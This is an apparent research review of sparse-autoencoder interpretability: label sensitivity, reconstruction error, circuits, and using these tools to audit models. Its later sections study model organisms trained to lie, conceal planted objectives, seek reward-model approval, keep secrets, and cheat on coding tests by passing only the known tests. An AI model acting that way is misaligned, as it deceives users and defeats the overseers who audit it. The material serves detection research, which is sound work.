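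| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The order of the columns matches how common each form probably is in training text. Readers can't learn about this gap from a label written from mostly English examples.

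The English and Russian figures are favorably biased because Karne selected latents that were already active on those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this bias, and its gap grows from almost nothing at layer 16 to nine percentage points at layer 53. Karne notes that a more general latent may be active in place of the missing one, in which case the dictionary still represents some of the content.

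The choice of dictionary may also have raised the miss rates. These SAEs had an L0 of 10 to 20, and Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in dictionaries with a lower L0. Too low an L0 can also make latents mix features together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a toy model with two features active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered every feature, while one with an L0 of 1.8 mixed a correlated feature into the other latents. They think most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

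Even an added adjective can change which latents are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions that described the object in more detail. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun became inactive, and the share rose as they added adjectives. They had expected the noun's latents to stay active and more to become active, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They tested 200 series of prompts on models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

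Absorption doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs behaved much like the others. The adjectives didn't strongly suppress the latents either. In the 270-million-parameter model, around 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to zero on the noun before the SAE applied its threshold, so the signal had faded rather than turned strongly negative. Up to about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers had been active earlier in the model's processing of the same phrase, so the model may have already used the information. An SAE applied to a single layer wouldn't show that.

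Some of the loss may be correct. A latent for "noun directly after *a*" should be inactive when an adjective comes between the two, and the lost latents had slightly lower label scores, which might mean that many of them track such context. But an auditor can't distinguish these cases from lost content latents by counting lost latents alone. Sensitivity measured on short, plain phrases may also overstate sensitivity on the long, complicated ones that a deployed model reads.

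### High scores without learned features

A high label score doesn't require a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations, then labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), scores from the random versions overlapped with those from the trained one. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

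The control suggests that labels can score well on a random network because the network still treats the same token in a similar way each time. An SAE can therefore find a direction for that token, and a label like "the word *table*" will predict the latent's activity almost perfectly. The latents from random models were mostly active on one or a few distinct tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. The scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small.

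A random network has learned nothing, yet a large share of the latents in its dictionary can still be labelled. This does not show that the labelled latents of trained models are equally trivial, and the difference in deeper layers suggests that many are not. But a dictionary's average score can't show how many of its labels describe something the model learned.

Label scores also don't measure how much a dictionary depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its paired latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of latents were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

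With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight, only about 1% would be missing from all of them. The higher actual figure suggests that most runs find a stable core of latents, and that each run also finds a large group that is nearly unique to it.

Latents that appeared in more dictionaries had higher scores on average, so some of those that appeared in only one may be noise. But other unique latents had excellent labels. One, labeled as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, scored 0.87. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary had almost nothing in common with it, so an auditor using that dictionary would have found no such entry.

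Training several dictionaries and pooling their latents would help, as would training for longer, which increased the overlap between dictionaries. Older ReLU SAEs were more consistent, and earlier studies reported that small dictionaries for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents. Agreement among the Gemma Scope SAEs is weak evidence of consistency because their developers started all of them from the same seed.

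### Errors on both sides of the boundary

Sorting latents into labelled and unlabelled therefore produces errors in both groups. Some unlabelled latents have a simple role that text-based scoring can't detect, like the one that makes a model write about reputation. Some labelled latents have a description that is right whenever they are active but doesn't show how often they fail to activate when the concept is present. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between label score and sensitivity, so raising the score threshold does little to reduce these failures.

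A labelled latent can leave part of its own concept uncovered, and an auditor who sees the label has no reason to look for the missing part. This adds to the argument against completeness claims, which was concerned only with unlabelled latents. Even if researchers confirmed the structural reading by showing that every unlabelled latent tracks position or grammar, the gaps in the labelled ones would remain.

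Claims that something is *present* suffer much less, because they need specificity and not sensitivity.

### What better labelling can fix

Defenders of automated labelling can reply that these are faults of early methods. Paulo and colleagues already proposed *intervention scoring*, which strengthens a latent while the model writes and measures how much more likely a scorer finds the label after reading the result. On Gemma 2 9B, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to get slightly higher intervention scores. That fits what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found when they compared labels based on activating texts with labels based on outputs.

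Newer pipelines use both kinds of evidence. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that interprets a latent's inputs and effects, and counts a success only if a single set of descriptions meets three criteria at once. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 label latents in dictionaries of about a million, using the texts that activate each latent and its effects on token scores. One latent is active only on the symbol "<=" in a particular kind of search algorithm, and its label, "Binary search loop condition", captures this.

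Their study also provides an independent check on the labels. Each layer of their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, contains 128 sub-networks, or experts, and they calculated which experts contribute most to each latent. For one expert, 87% of the sampled latents had labels about Java programming, compared with 2% for the other experts. The grouping by expert didn't use the labels, so this agreement would be very unlikely if the labels were mostly arbitrary. This is good evidence that the labels correctly describe what activates the latents, but it doesn't show that the Java latents cover all Java code.

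A larger explainer model may not fix that. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than those of Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to human labels. Karne found almost the same gap between the Serbian alphabets with two explainer models of different strength. This suggests that the problem is in the latents, which fail to activate on some text however well they are labelled.

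Labels could still reflect these limits more accurately. Karne suggests drawing the examples from several languages and flagging latents that respond inconsistently to equivalent text. A pipeline could also attach a sensitivity estimate like that of Tian and colleagues to each label. If such a test showed that a latent labelled "deception" responds only to English stories about betrayal, correcting the label would keep an auditor from assuming that the latent covers a misleading business email in Serbian. The number of labelled latents would not change, but the auditor would know that the dictionary covers less than the original labels implied.

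## What the reconstruction error contains

Unlike a dictionary latent, the reconstruction error has no label that an auditor could test and correct. Most early work measured how much the error harmed the model's predictions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what it contains. They use "dark matter" for all the variance an SAE leaves unexplained, whereas Olah had used it for features that nobody has found. It matters a great deal how far the two overlap.

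### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues ran 300 texts through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and applied the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct those tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted the size of the error well, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The paper gives this range for all its SAEs, but also reports low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. In most layers, the token's identity, the activation's length and the number of active latents were much worse predictors.

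The error vector itself is harder to predict. Engels and colleagues looked for the matrix $B$ that comes closest to producing the error from the activation, and split the error accordingly:

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x}) = B\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}(\mathbf{x})$$

They call $B\mathbf{x}$ the linear error and the rest, $\mathbf{r}(\mathbf{x})$, the nonlinear error. The linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, with lower shares in SAEs that were wider or had more active latents.

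Missing features are the simplest source of linear error. Suppose the SAE never learned a feature whose direction $\mathbf{v}$ is a unit vector at right angles to all the others. The feature's strength is $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, so the SAE leaves an error of $(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{x}$, which is linear in the activation $\mathbf{x}$. Errors introduced by the SAE itself usually aren't linear. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 leaves an error of 1.9 when its feature has a strength of 1.9 and no error when the strength is 2.1, a jump that no linear map can produce.

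Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of three parts:

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{i>m} w_i\,\mathbf{y}_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \;\text{Dense}(\mathbf{x})\; + \;\text{Introduced}(\mathbf{x})$$

The SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, and the sum covers the remaining features, where feature $i$ has strength $w_i$ and direction $\mathbf{y}_i$. The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as noise or variables that the model stores in a nonlinear format. The introduced part consists of the SAE's mistakes about the features it learned.

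To check whether $B$ separates these parts, they needed activations whose true features they knew. They used the SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations and hid some of the latents. They then added noise to the artificial activations to simulate the dense part, and to the SAE's output to simulate introduced error. The method's estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the first noise, and its estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the second. They infer that linear error is mostly absent features and the dense part, while nonlinear error is mostly introduced. If they are right, the SAE itself produces most of the nonlinear error, and that portion contains no model features for an inventory to list.

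### How the two parts behave

Tests on real errors mostly support this picture, though not strongly. One test uses the length of each part. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features with unit directions $\mathbf{y}_i$, and feature $i$ always has strength $s_i$ when active, the vector's squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. The dot product of the vector with $\sum_i s_i\,\mathbf{y}_i$ gives exactly that number, so the length of a vector built from sparse features should be easy to predict linearly. Across 329 SAEs, the length of the linear error was notably easier to predict than that of the nonlinear error.

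Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary with 16,384 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE for the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated labelling. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the supposed mistakes, with latents almost as easy to describe as those for the linear error, possibly because mistakes can be systematic. For example, an SAE that always overestimates one latent in legal texts would leave an error with a constant direction and a sensible-looking label.

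Both parts affect the model's predictions. Adding either one back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of the part added, with the linear error perhaps helping slightly more. This result doesn't distinguish missing features from mistakes, since correcting a mistake lowers the loss just as restoring a missing feature does.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that nonlinear error is mostly mistakes. Gradient pursuit keeps a dictionary's directions but replaces the encoder with a slower search that chooses the active latents for each activation. If the encoder had been choosing badly, this search should have removed much of the nonlinear error. It reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error does consist of mistakes, they must come mainly from the dictionary's directions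 or from the limit on how many latents can be active. SAEs on the components that feed into layer 20 also predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of it overlaps with what other dictionaries represent.

### Where a rare feature would end up

The split has a weakness that matters for safety claims. The best matrix $B$ minimizes the average squared error, and reproducing a feature that is almost never active barely lowers that average.

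Take the earlier example of a missing feature that is active on one token in a million with a strength of 30, in activations with a norm of 100, and let the activations have 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the SAE rebuilds everything else perfectly, and the other features spread their variance evenly over all directions. They then contribute a variance of about $10{,}000/4{,}096 \approx 2.4$ along the missing feature's direction, while the feature itself contributes only 0.0009. To predict the feature's strength, the best linear rule multiplies the activation along that direction by

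$$\frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 2.4} \approx 0.0004$$

On the token where the feature is active with a strength of 30, $B$ recovers a strength of about 0.01. The remaining 29.99 counts as nonlinear error, even though the feature is perfectly linear.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and $B$ would do better with a feature in a direction where they vary little. But Engels and colleagues had a similar problem. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and hid some of the directions without adding noise, so all the error came from missing features. Their method should have found no nonlinear error, but it found some, and it found the most when they hid an intermediate share of the directions. They suggest this happened because random directions lack the structure of real latents, which may be right. Still, their conclusion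 that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features is about where most of the variance is, and a rare feature contributes almost no variance.

### The floor under the scaling curve

Widening a dictionary reduces its error, but apparently not to zero. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues took the SAEs with closest to 60 active latents per token and fitted their FVU as a function of the number of latents $W$:

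$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The second term shrinks as $W$ grows, though a dictionary has to be about nine times as wide to halve it. The 0.186 stays. Nonlinear error accounts for about 0.122 of that floor, and it was roughly the same at every width. The other 0.064 is linear error that widening doesn't remove. Engels and colleagues interpret the shrinking term as absent features, because it is the only part of the error that falls as the SAE learns more of them. The fit gives these values:

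| Latents | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.190 |

If the fit is right, about 85% of the error at a million latents would remain however many more latents were added. Widening the dictionary would therefore not make an inventory complete even in the weakest sense, where the dictionary reconstructs nearly all the variance, at least with SAEs of this kind and sparsity.

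We can learn much less from the floor about whether the inventory lists every variable the model uses. If the floor consists of noise and the SAE's own mistakes, a dictionary could contain every feature and still never get its error below 0.186. A dictionary close to the floor could also be missing many features. At a million latents, absent features account for only 0.033 of the variance, but the rare feature in the example above contributes so little that it would take about 370,000 like it to make up that amount.

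The extrapolation is uncertain because the fit has three adjustable parameters and uses seven SAEs, the widest of which is 64 times as wide as the narrowest. A power law with no floor can match the fitted values at both ends of that range. In the middle, at 131,072 latents, it gives an FVU of 0.261, while the fit with a floor gives 0.251. At a billion latents, the power law with no floor gives 0.12 and the fit with a floor gives 0.19. The evidence for the floor therefore depends on differences of about 0.01 within the fitted range, and the SAEs also differ slightly in how many latents are active, which affects the FVU.

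Gao and colleagues' fit for SAEs trained on GPT-4 also has an error floor. They fitted the normalised squared error as $0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$, where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. This independent result makes it less likely that the floor is a quirk of Gemma Scope. The heights of the two floors aren't comparable, because one fit varies compute and the other varies width.

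The nonlinear error stayed flat as dictionaries got wider in the layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, a middle layer in each Gemma model. In four other layers it fell somewhat, although those layers have too few SAEs for a firm conclusion. The error also falls when more latents can be active at once, so the floor of 0.186 applies to about 60 active latents per token. Researchers can lower it by allowing more active latents, but they then have more latents to read for each token.

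### The dispute over "pathological" errors

For a while, SAE errors seemed to do more damage than their size could explain. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised a model's loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological. The finding was worrying because it suggested that training an SAE to make its errors smaller was a poor way to make them harmless.

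Two later studies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim, changed the comparison by moving the activation along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared.

The choice of baseline matters because a model doesn't use all directions equally. Suppose real activations vary along only 100 of 1,000 dimensions, and only those 100 affect later layers. A random step of length 10 has about a tenth of its squared length in those dimensions, so its length there is about 3.2. A step of the same length towards another real activation lies entirely within them, so its length there is 10. Gurnee's random steps probably had a mild effect for a similar reason.

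The new baseline removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. It doesn't show that they are harmless, because the baseline, which moves an activation towards an unrelated one, is itself harmful. Gurnee's original finding that the errors hurt more than random steps still holds, so they must lie disproportionately in directions the model is sensitive to. This would happen if the errors contained missing features, but also if the SAE had found the right features and misjudged their strengths, so the result favours neither explanation.

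### Error terms in circuit studies

An average over web text can understate the error on particular prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured it on prompts for six tasks, including two-digit addition and science exam questions. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, about 100 of them active per token. The FVU ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22, so late in the model the dictionary left more than half of the variance unexplained. This may be partly because prompts that follow a template produce similar activations, so there is less variance to explain and the same error makes up a larger share of it.

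Researchers who trace circuits through SAEs have to decide how to handle an error this large. Li and Subramani computed it on the original prompt and held it fixed while they removed latents, so the model behaved exactly as usual until they removed one. But any information about the task in the error also stays in place, so the test can make a latent look less necessary than it is.

In at least one task, the reconstruction error was not enough to keep the model working. The model had to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to". On each prompt, 10,700 to 31,100 latents received a score, and Li and Subramani removed the 10% that mattered most. They left every error vector in place, yet the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Removing more than a thousand latents may have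 disrupted the model in other ways too, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the error contains the whole answer.

Removing the error instead can be just as destructive. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a LessWrong post, examined a circuit in the same model that makes verbs agree with their subjects across a relative clause. Removing the residual-stream error terms from the circuit completely destroyed its performance. A commenter on the post asked whether related results came from the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. If the linear part is responsible, the circuit probably depends on features that the dictionary lacks. The commenter thought an effect of the nonlinear part alone would have a fairly boring explanation.

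Some studies include the reconstruction error in the circuit as a separate component. This keeps the circuit accurate, but an auditor who traces the inputs of a deception latent may reach an error term and be unable to trace any further.

### Dictionaries for a single domain

Some of the error depends on what text the SAE was trained on. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the same dictionary sizes as Gemma Scope. Their SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every level of sparsity. The latents were also more specific to medicine. Their examples include latents for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while their examples from Gemma Scope include latents for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

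This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of features that a general dictionary has no room for. The linear error shrank in the medical SAEs, as it should if they had learned those features, but the nonlinear error did not. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but also report that nonlinear error made up a larger share of the activations' variance than with Gemma Scope. Both can be true if the linear error fell by more than the nonlinear error rose.

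O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. That goes further than the evidence, since linear error can be low even when many rare features are missing. It is also hard to choose a domain for testing a claim that a model never deceives its users. A deployed model processes every kind of text, and a medical dictionary need not include a feature that is active only in contract negotiations, for example. The approach seems more useful for dangers that arise in a recognisable kind of text. They cite one such case, in which SAEs trained on general text lacked the features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

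### What each reading can claim

The structural reading plausibly explains the linear error that widening doesn't remove. Rare features have too little variance to contribute much of this error, but dense variables can because the sparsity penalty discourages SAEs from representing them fully. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs largely fail to learn some large linear subspaces, and they suggest adding a small dense channel to capture them. Position and output confidence are natural candidates for what these subspaces contain. But none of these studies identified the variables, so calling the linear error structural is still a guess.

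The opposing hidden-computation reading is that the remainder could hold computation that matters for safety. Its supporters can point out that some circuits fail without the error, that medical SAEs found features general ones had missed, and that a rare feature could sit in either part of the error without affecting the averages. But this evidence doesn't show that any of the content is dangerous, because none of the experiments looked in the error for deception or anything else related to safety. They measured variance, average loss, label scores and performance on ordinary tasks. Finding dangerous content would take probes trained on the error.

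### Circuits without reconstruction error

Another option is to avoid reconstruction. Every layer of a language model contains an MLP, a sub-network whose neurons each produce one number. The MLP's output is a fixed weighted sum of those numbers, so a list of the neurons accounts for it exactly. Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed circuits made of neurons would be too large and too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these circuits need not be large.

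Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline. They used the neurons inside the MLP, before the weighted sum, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's contribution, around 200 neurons were enough. Setting all other neurons to their average values barely weakened the model's preference for the correct verb, while setting those 200 to their averages almost eliminated it. Circuits made of SAE latents were about the same size, but they could include error terms.

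By design, these circuits have no reconstruction error in the MLPs, so one half of the remainder is gone. The labelling problem remains and may be worse. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The descriptions can also miss what a neuron tracks. In one grammar circuit, the automatic description of the highest-scoring neuron was about occurrences of "it" and "may". After reading its examples, the researchers interpreted the neuron as tracking singular nouns and third-person pronouns, with positive values for the English "it" and negative values for various Russian nouns and pronouns.

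A list of neurons is also an example of an inventory that is complete only in the weakest sense. Anyone can list all 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, but if the model uses superposition, many of its features have no entry of their own in that list.

Li and Subramani compared circuits of latents with circuits of neurons in Gemma 2 2B. The latent circuits averaged 226 entries and the neuron circuits 2,242, but removing either kind damaged the tasks about equally and was about equally specific to each task. Part of the size difference arises because they selected a tenth of the scored latents but a tenth of all neurons. Even so, doing the same damage took roughly ten times as many neurons as latents, so avoiding the reconstruction error in this model makes the list about ten times as long. Both kinds of circuit also changed a lot from one prompt to the next. On average, entries that recurred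 in at least half of a task's prompts made up only 17% of each prompt's circuit for latents and 9% for neurons.

Neurons don't cover everything the model does, either. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, have no neurons of this kind. To score the neurons, Arora and colleagues treat the tokens that each head attends to as fixed, so the resulting circuit doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. They note that their approach would also work with other techniques that have no reconstruction error, such as one that factorises the MLP's activations into groups of neurons.

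Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions in the text, so they didn't seem to carry information about any particular task. They resemble the dense latents in an SAE. Removing them makes the circuits easier to read but doesn't explain what the neurons do.

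## Tests that would tell the two readings apart

Most measurements of the remainder fit both the structural reading and the hidden-computation reading. When the reconstruction error lowers a model's average loss, it might carry information about the model's place in a sentence or about a plan to mislead the user. To separate the readings, researchers need experiments for which the two predict different results.

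The readings also need different amounts of evidence. Finding that one variable in the remainder drives deception would be enough to show that the remainder can hold computation that matters for safety. The structural reading is about what most of the remainder contains, so a good sample can support it.

### Removing the remainder

Suppose a model sometimes lies when lying would benefit it. Researchers could switch off its unlabelled latents, or delete the reconstruction error, and see whether it still lies. If the remainder is structural, the model should get worse at everything, including lying, by about the same amount. If the remainder holds something specific to deception, lying should change far more than the model's other behaviour.

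Almost any removal harms a model, so this test needs a control. Li and Subramani use one that would adapt well. When they remove a circuit, they compare the damage with that from removing a random set of other components, with the same number of each type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here the "acc" terms are the model's accuracy on the task after the random removal, after the circuit's removal, and with nothing removed. With latents, the random set should also match the circuit in how often and how strongly its members are active, because removing ten dense latents changes much more of an activation than removing ten rare ones. The error has no parts to match, but a researcher could replace the error at each token with the error from an unrelated text, which keeps its usual size and breaks its link to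 the input. If the replacement restores the lying as well as the real error does, the lying didn't depend on anything specific in the error.

Beating a random control is not enough, as Li and Subramani also found. They removed circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, and most of these did more damage than the random sets. But removing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits were mostly general machinery. Latents for position or output confidence might pass the random control for the same reason, so the experiment also has to measure an unrelated ability. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

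| Condition | Lies when tempted | Correct answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 40% | 80% |
| Matched random latents removed | 36% | 72% |
| Unlabelled latents removed, if they are structural | 20% | 40% |
| Unlabelled latents removed, if some are specific to lying | 10% | 70% |

In the third row, lying falls by half, but so does everything else. Lying might instead rise if the remainder contained something that restrained it.

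The studies that removed error terms from a circuit for subject–verb agreement came close to this experiment, but they measured grammar. Repeating them on a model that lies would take fairly few resources. But a null result would be hard to interpret, because later layers can compensate for a missing part and the test covers only bad behaviour that the model already shows on the chosen prompts.

### Probing the error for harmful intent

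A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with weights learned from labelled examples. Researchers can train three probes to detect harmful intent or deception, one on the full activation, one on the SAE's reconstruction and one on the error. The reconstruction probe should do about as well as the full-activation probe if the error is structural, and worse if the error holds something relevant.

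In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the activation with the reconstruction. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked for something innocuous, such as the number of words in it. The hardest test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not seen in training.

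They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The probe on the full activation scored at least 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The probe on Gemma Scope's reconstruction scored 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it misranked about one pair in 20, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the full activation. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data reduced the gap on these prompts to 0.039.

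Probes that used only a few latents also did poorly. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected it to do better, because a probe with so few inputs should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

They took the reconstruction result as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. If they are right, the error contains something that matters for safety, which is much more direct evidence for the hidden-computation reading than a change in average loss. But the probe may have learned the wrong cues from reconstructions that still contained the right ones. Its near-perfect score on familiar prompts shows that little was missing from those reconstructions. Researchers could check by training a probe on reconstructions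 of some of the unfamiliar prompts and testing it on the rest. A score of 0.999 would show that the reconstructions still contained the information.

A probe trained on the error alone would be easy to misread, because it could detect a feature the dictionary already has. Suppose an SAE has an excellent latent for harmful intent but always underestimates its strength by 10%. The error then contains the missing 10%, and a probe could detect harmful intent from it. A better test is to measure how much adding the error improves a probe that already has the reconstruction. Running the same comparison on a harmless property, such as the prompt's language, would show whether any improvement is specific to safety.

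Other comparisons also favour ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones, and did so mainly when many of the labels were wrong. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better. SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data, since a latent for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods.

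An SAE could do badly in these comparisons because it lacks the concept, or because the concept is a loose mixture of many others that a trained probe can combine. The poor results for small sets of latents are therefore weaker evidence about the remainder than the gap between the activation and the full reconstruction is.

Deception is harder to probe for than harmful intent, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a model believes what it writes. Latents labelled "deception" were mostly inactive when models lied in a party game, and a probe could show whether information about the lying was elsewhere in the activation. But the probe would have to be trained on examples of real deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an earlier hope of getting them by fine-tuning models to lie, but now doubts that this solves the problem. Standard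 fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour more than its beliefs, so it may teach the model to lie by reflex, and a probe trained on those lies might miss strategic deception.

### Hiding an objective and looking for it

Researchers who plant an objective in a model know what an audit should find, so they can check whether the objective appears in labelled latents, as the structural reading would suggest, or only in the remainder. They need the original model as a control, to show that a latent reflects the objective and not the prompt. They also need an auditor without interpretability tools, since ordinary questions may be enough to expose the objective.

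*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known exercise of this kind. Its model had learned to seek high scores from the reward models used in training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* credits the success to teams that inspected the active features. Interpretable latents therefore revealed at least part of the objective. But searching the training data also worked well, so the exercise doesn't show that the dictionary was necessary.

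A simpler secret appeared almost perfectly in the dictionary. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to give hints about the word "smile" without ever using it. One of the 16,000 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary corresponded to the word and was strongly active on several tokens of the model's hints. Gemma Scope was trained before this model existed, so the model had presumably reused an ordinary representation of smiling. An objective that required a new feature would be a harder test, because an older dictionary would have no latent for it. A fair test would require fine-tuning the SAE on the altered model first.

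In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. Information from SAEs helped an auditor model guess the secrets. The same information taken from the original models mostly didn't help, so the signal came from the secret. But prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer for it (for example, "My secret is:"), was more effective, revealing the instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

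Cywiński and colleagues chose which latents to show the auditor by multiplying each latent's average activation by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. The logarithm is 0.69 for a latent active on half of all tokens and 6.9 for one active on a thousandth of them, so the denser latent needs ten times the average activation to rank equally. This is a reasonable way to skip latents for position and grammar, but ranking latents this way partly assumes the structural reading, and the audit would probably miss a secret held in a dense latent.

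AuditBench is the broadest of these audits. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and one of four combinations of training methods. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones now outperform, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool had another model write varied text openings for the target to complete, and raised success to 58.0%. SAEs helped little with any of the four training combinations.

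Latents did help in one case. A model with a hidden bias against AI regulation had active latents for AI governance and criticism of government. With these as clues, the investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. With prefills written by another model, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

In another case, a model had learned to cheat at programming by writing code that only passed the known tests. The SAE revealed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions and never worked out what the model was doing. So a failed SAE audit doesn't prove that the objective is in the remainder, because the investigator may have ignored a well-labelled latent. To tell the two readings apart, researchers have to measure where the objective is as well as whether anyone found it.

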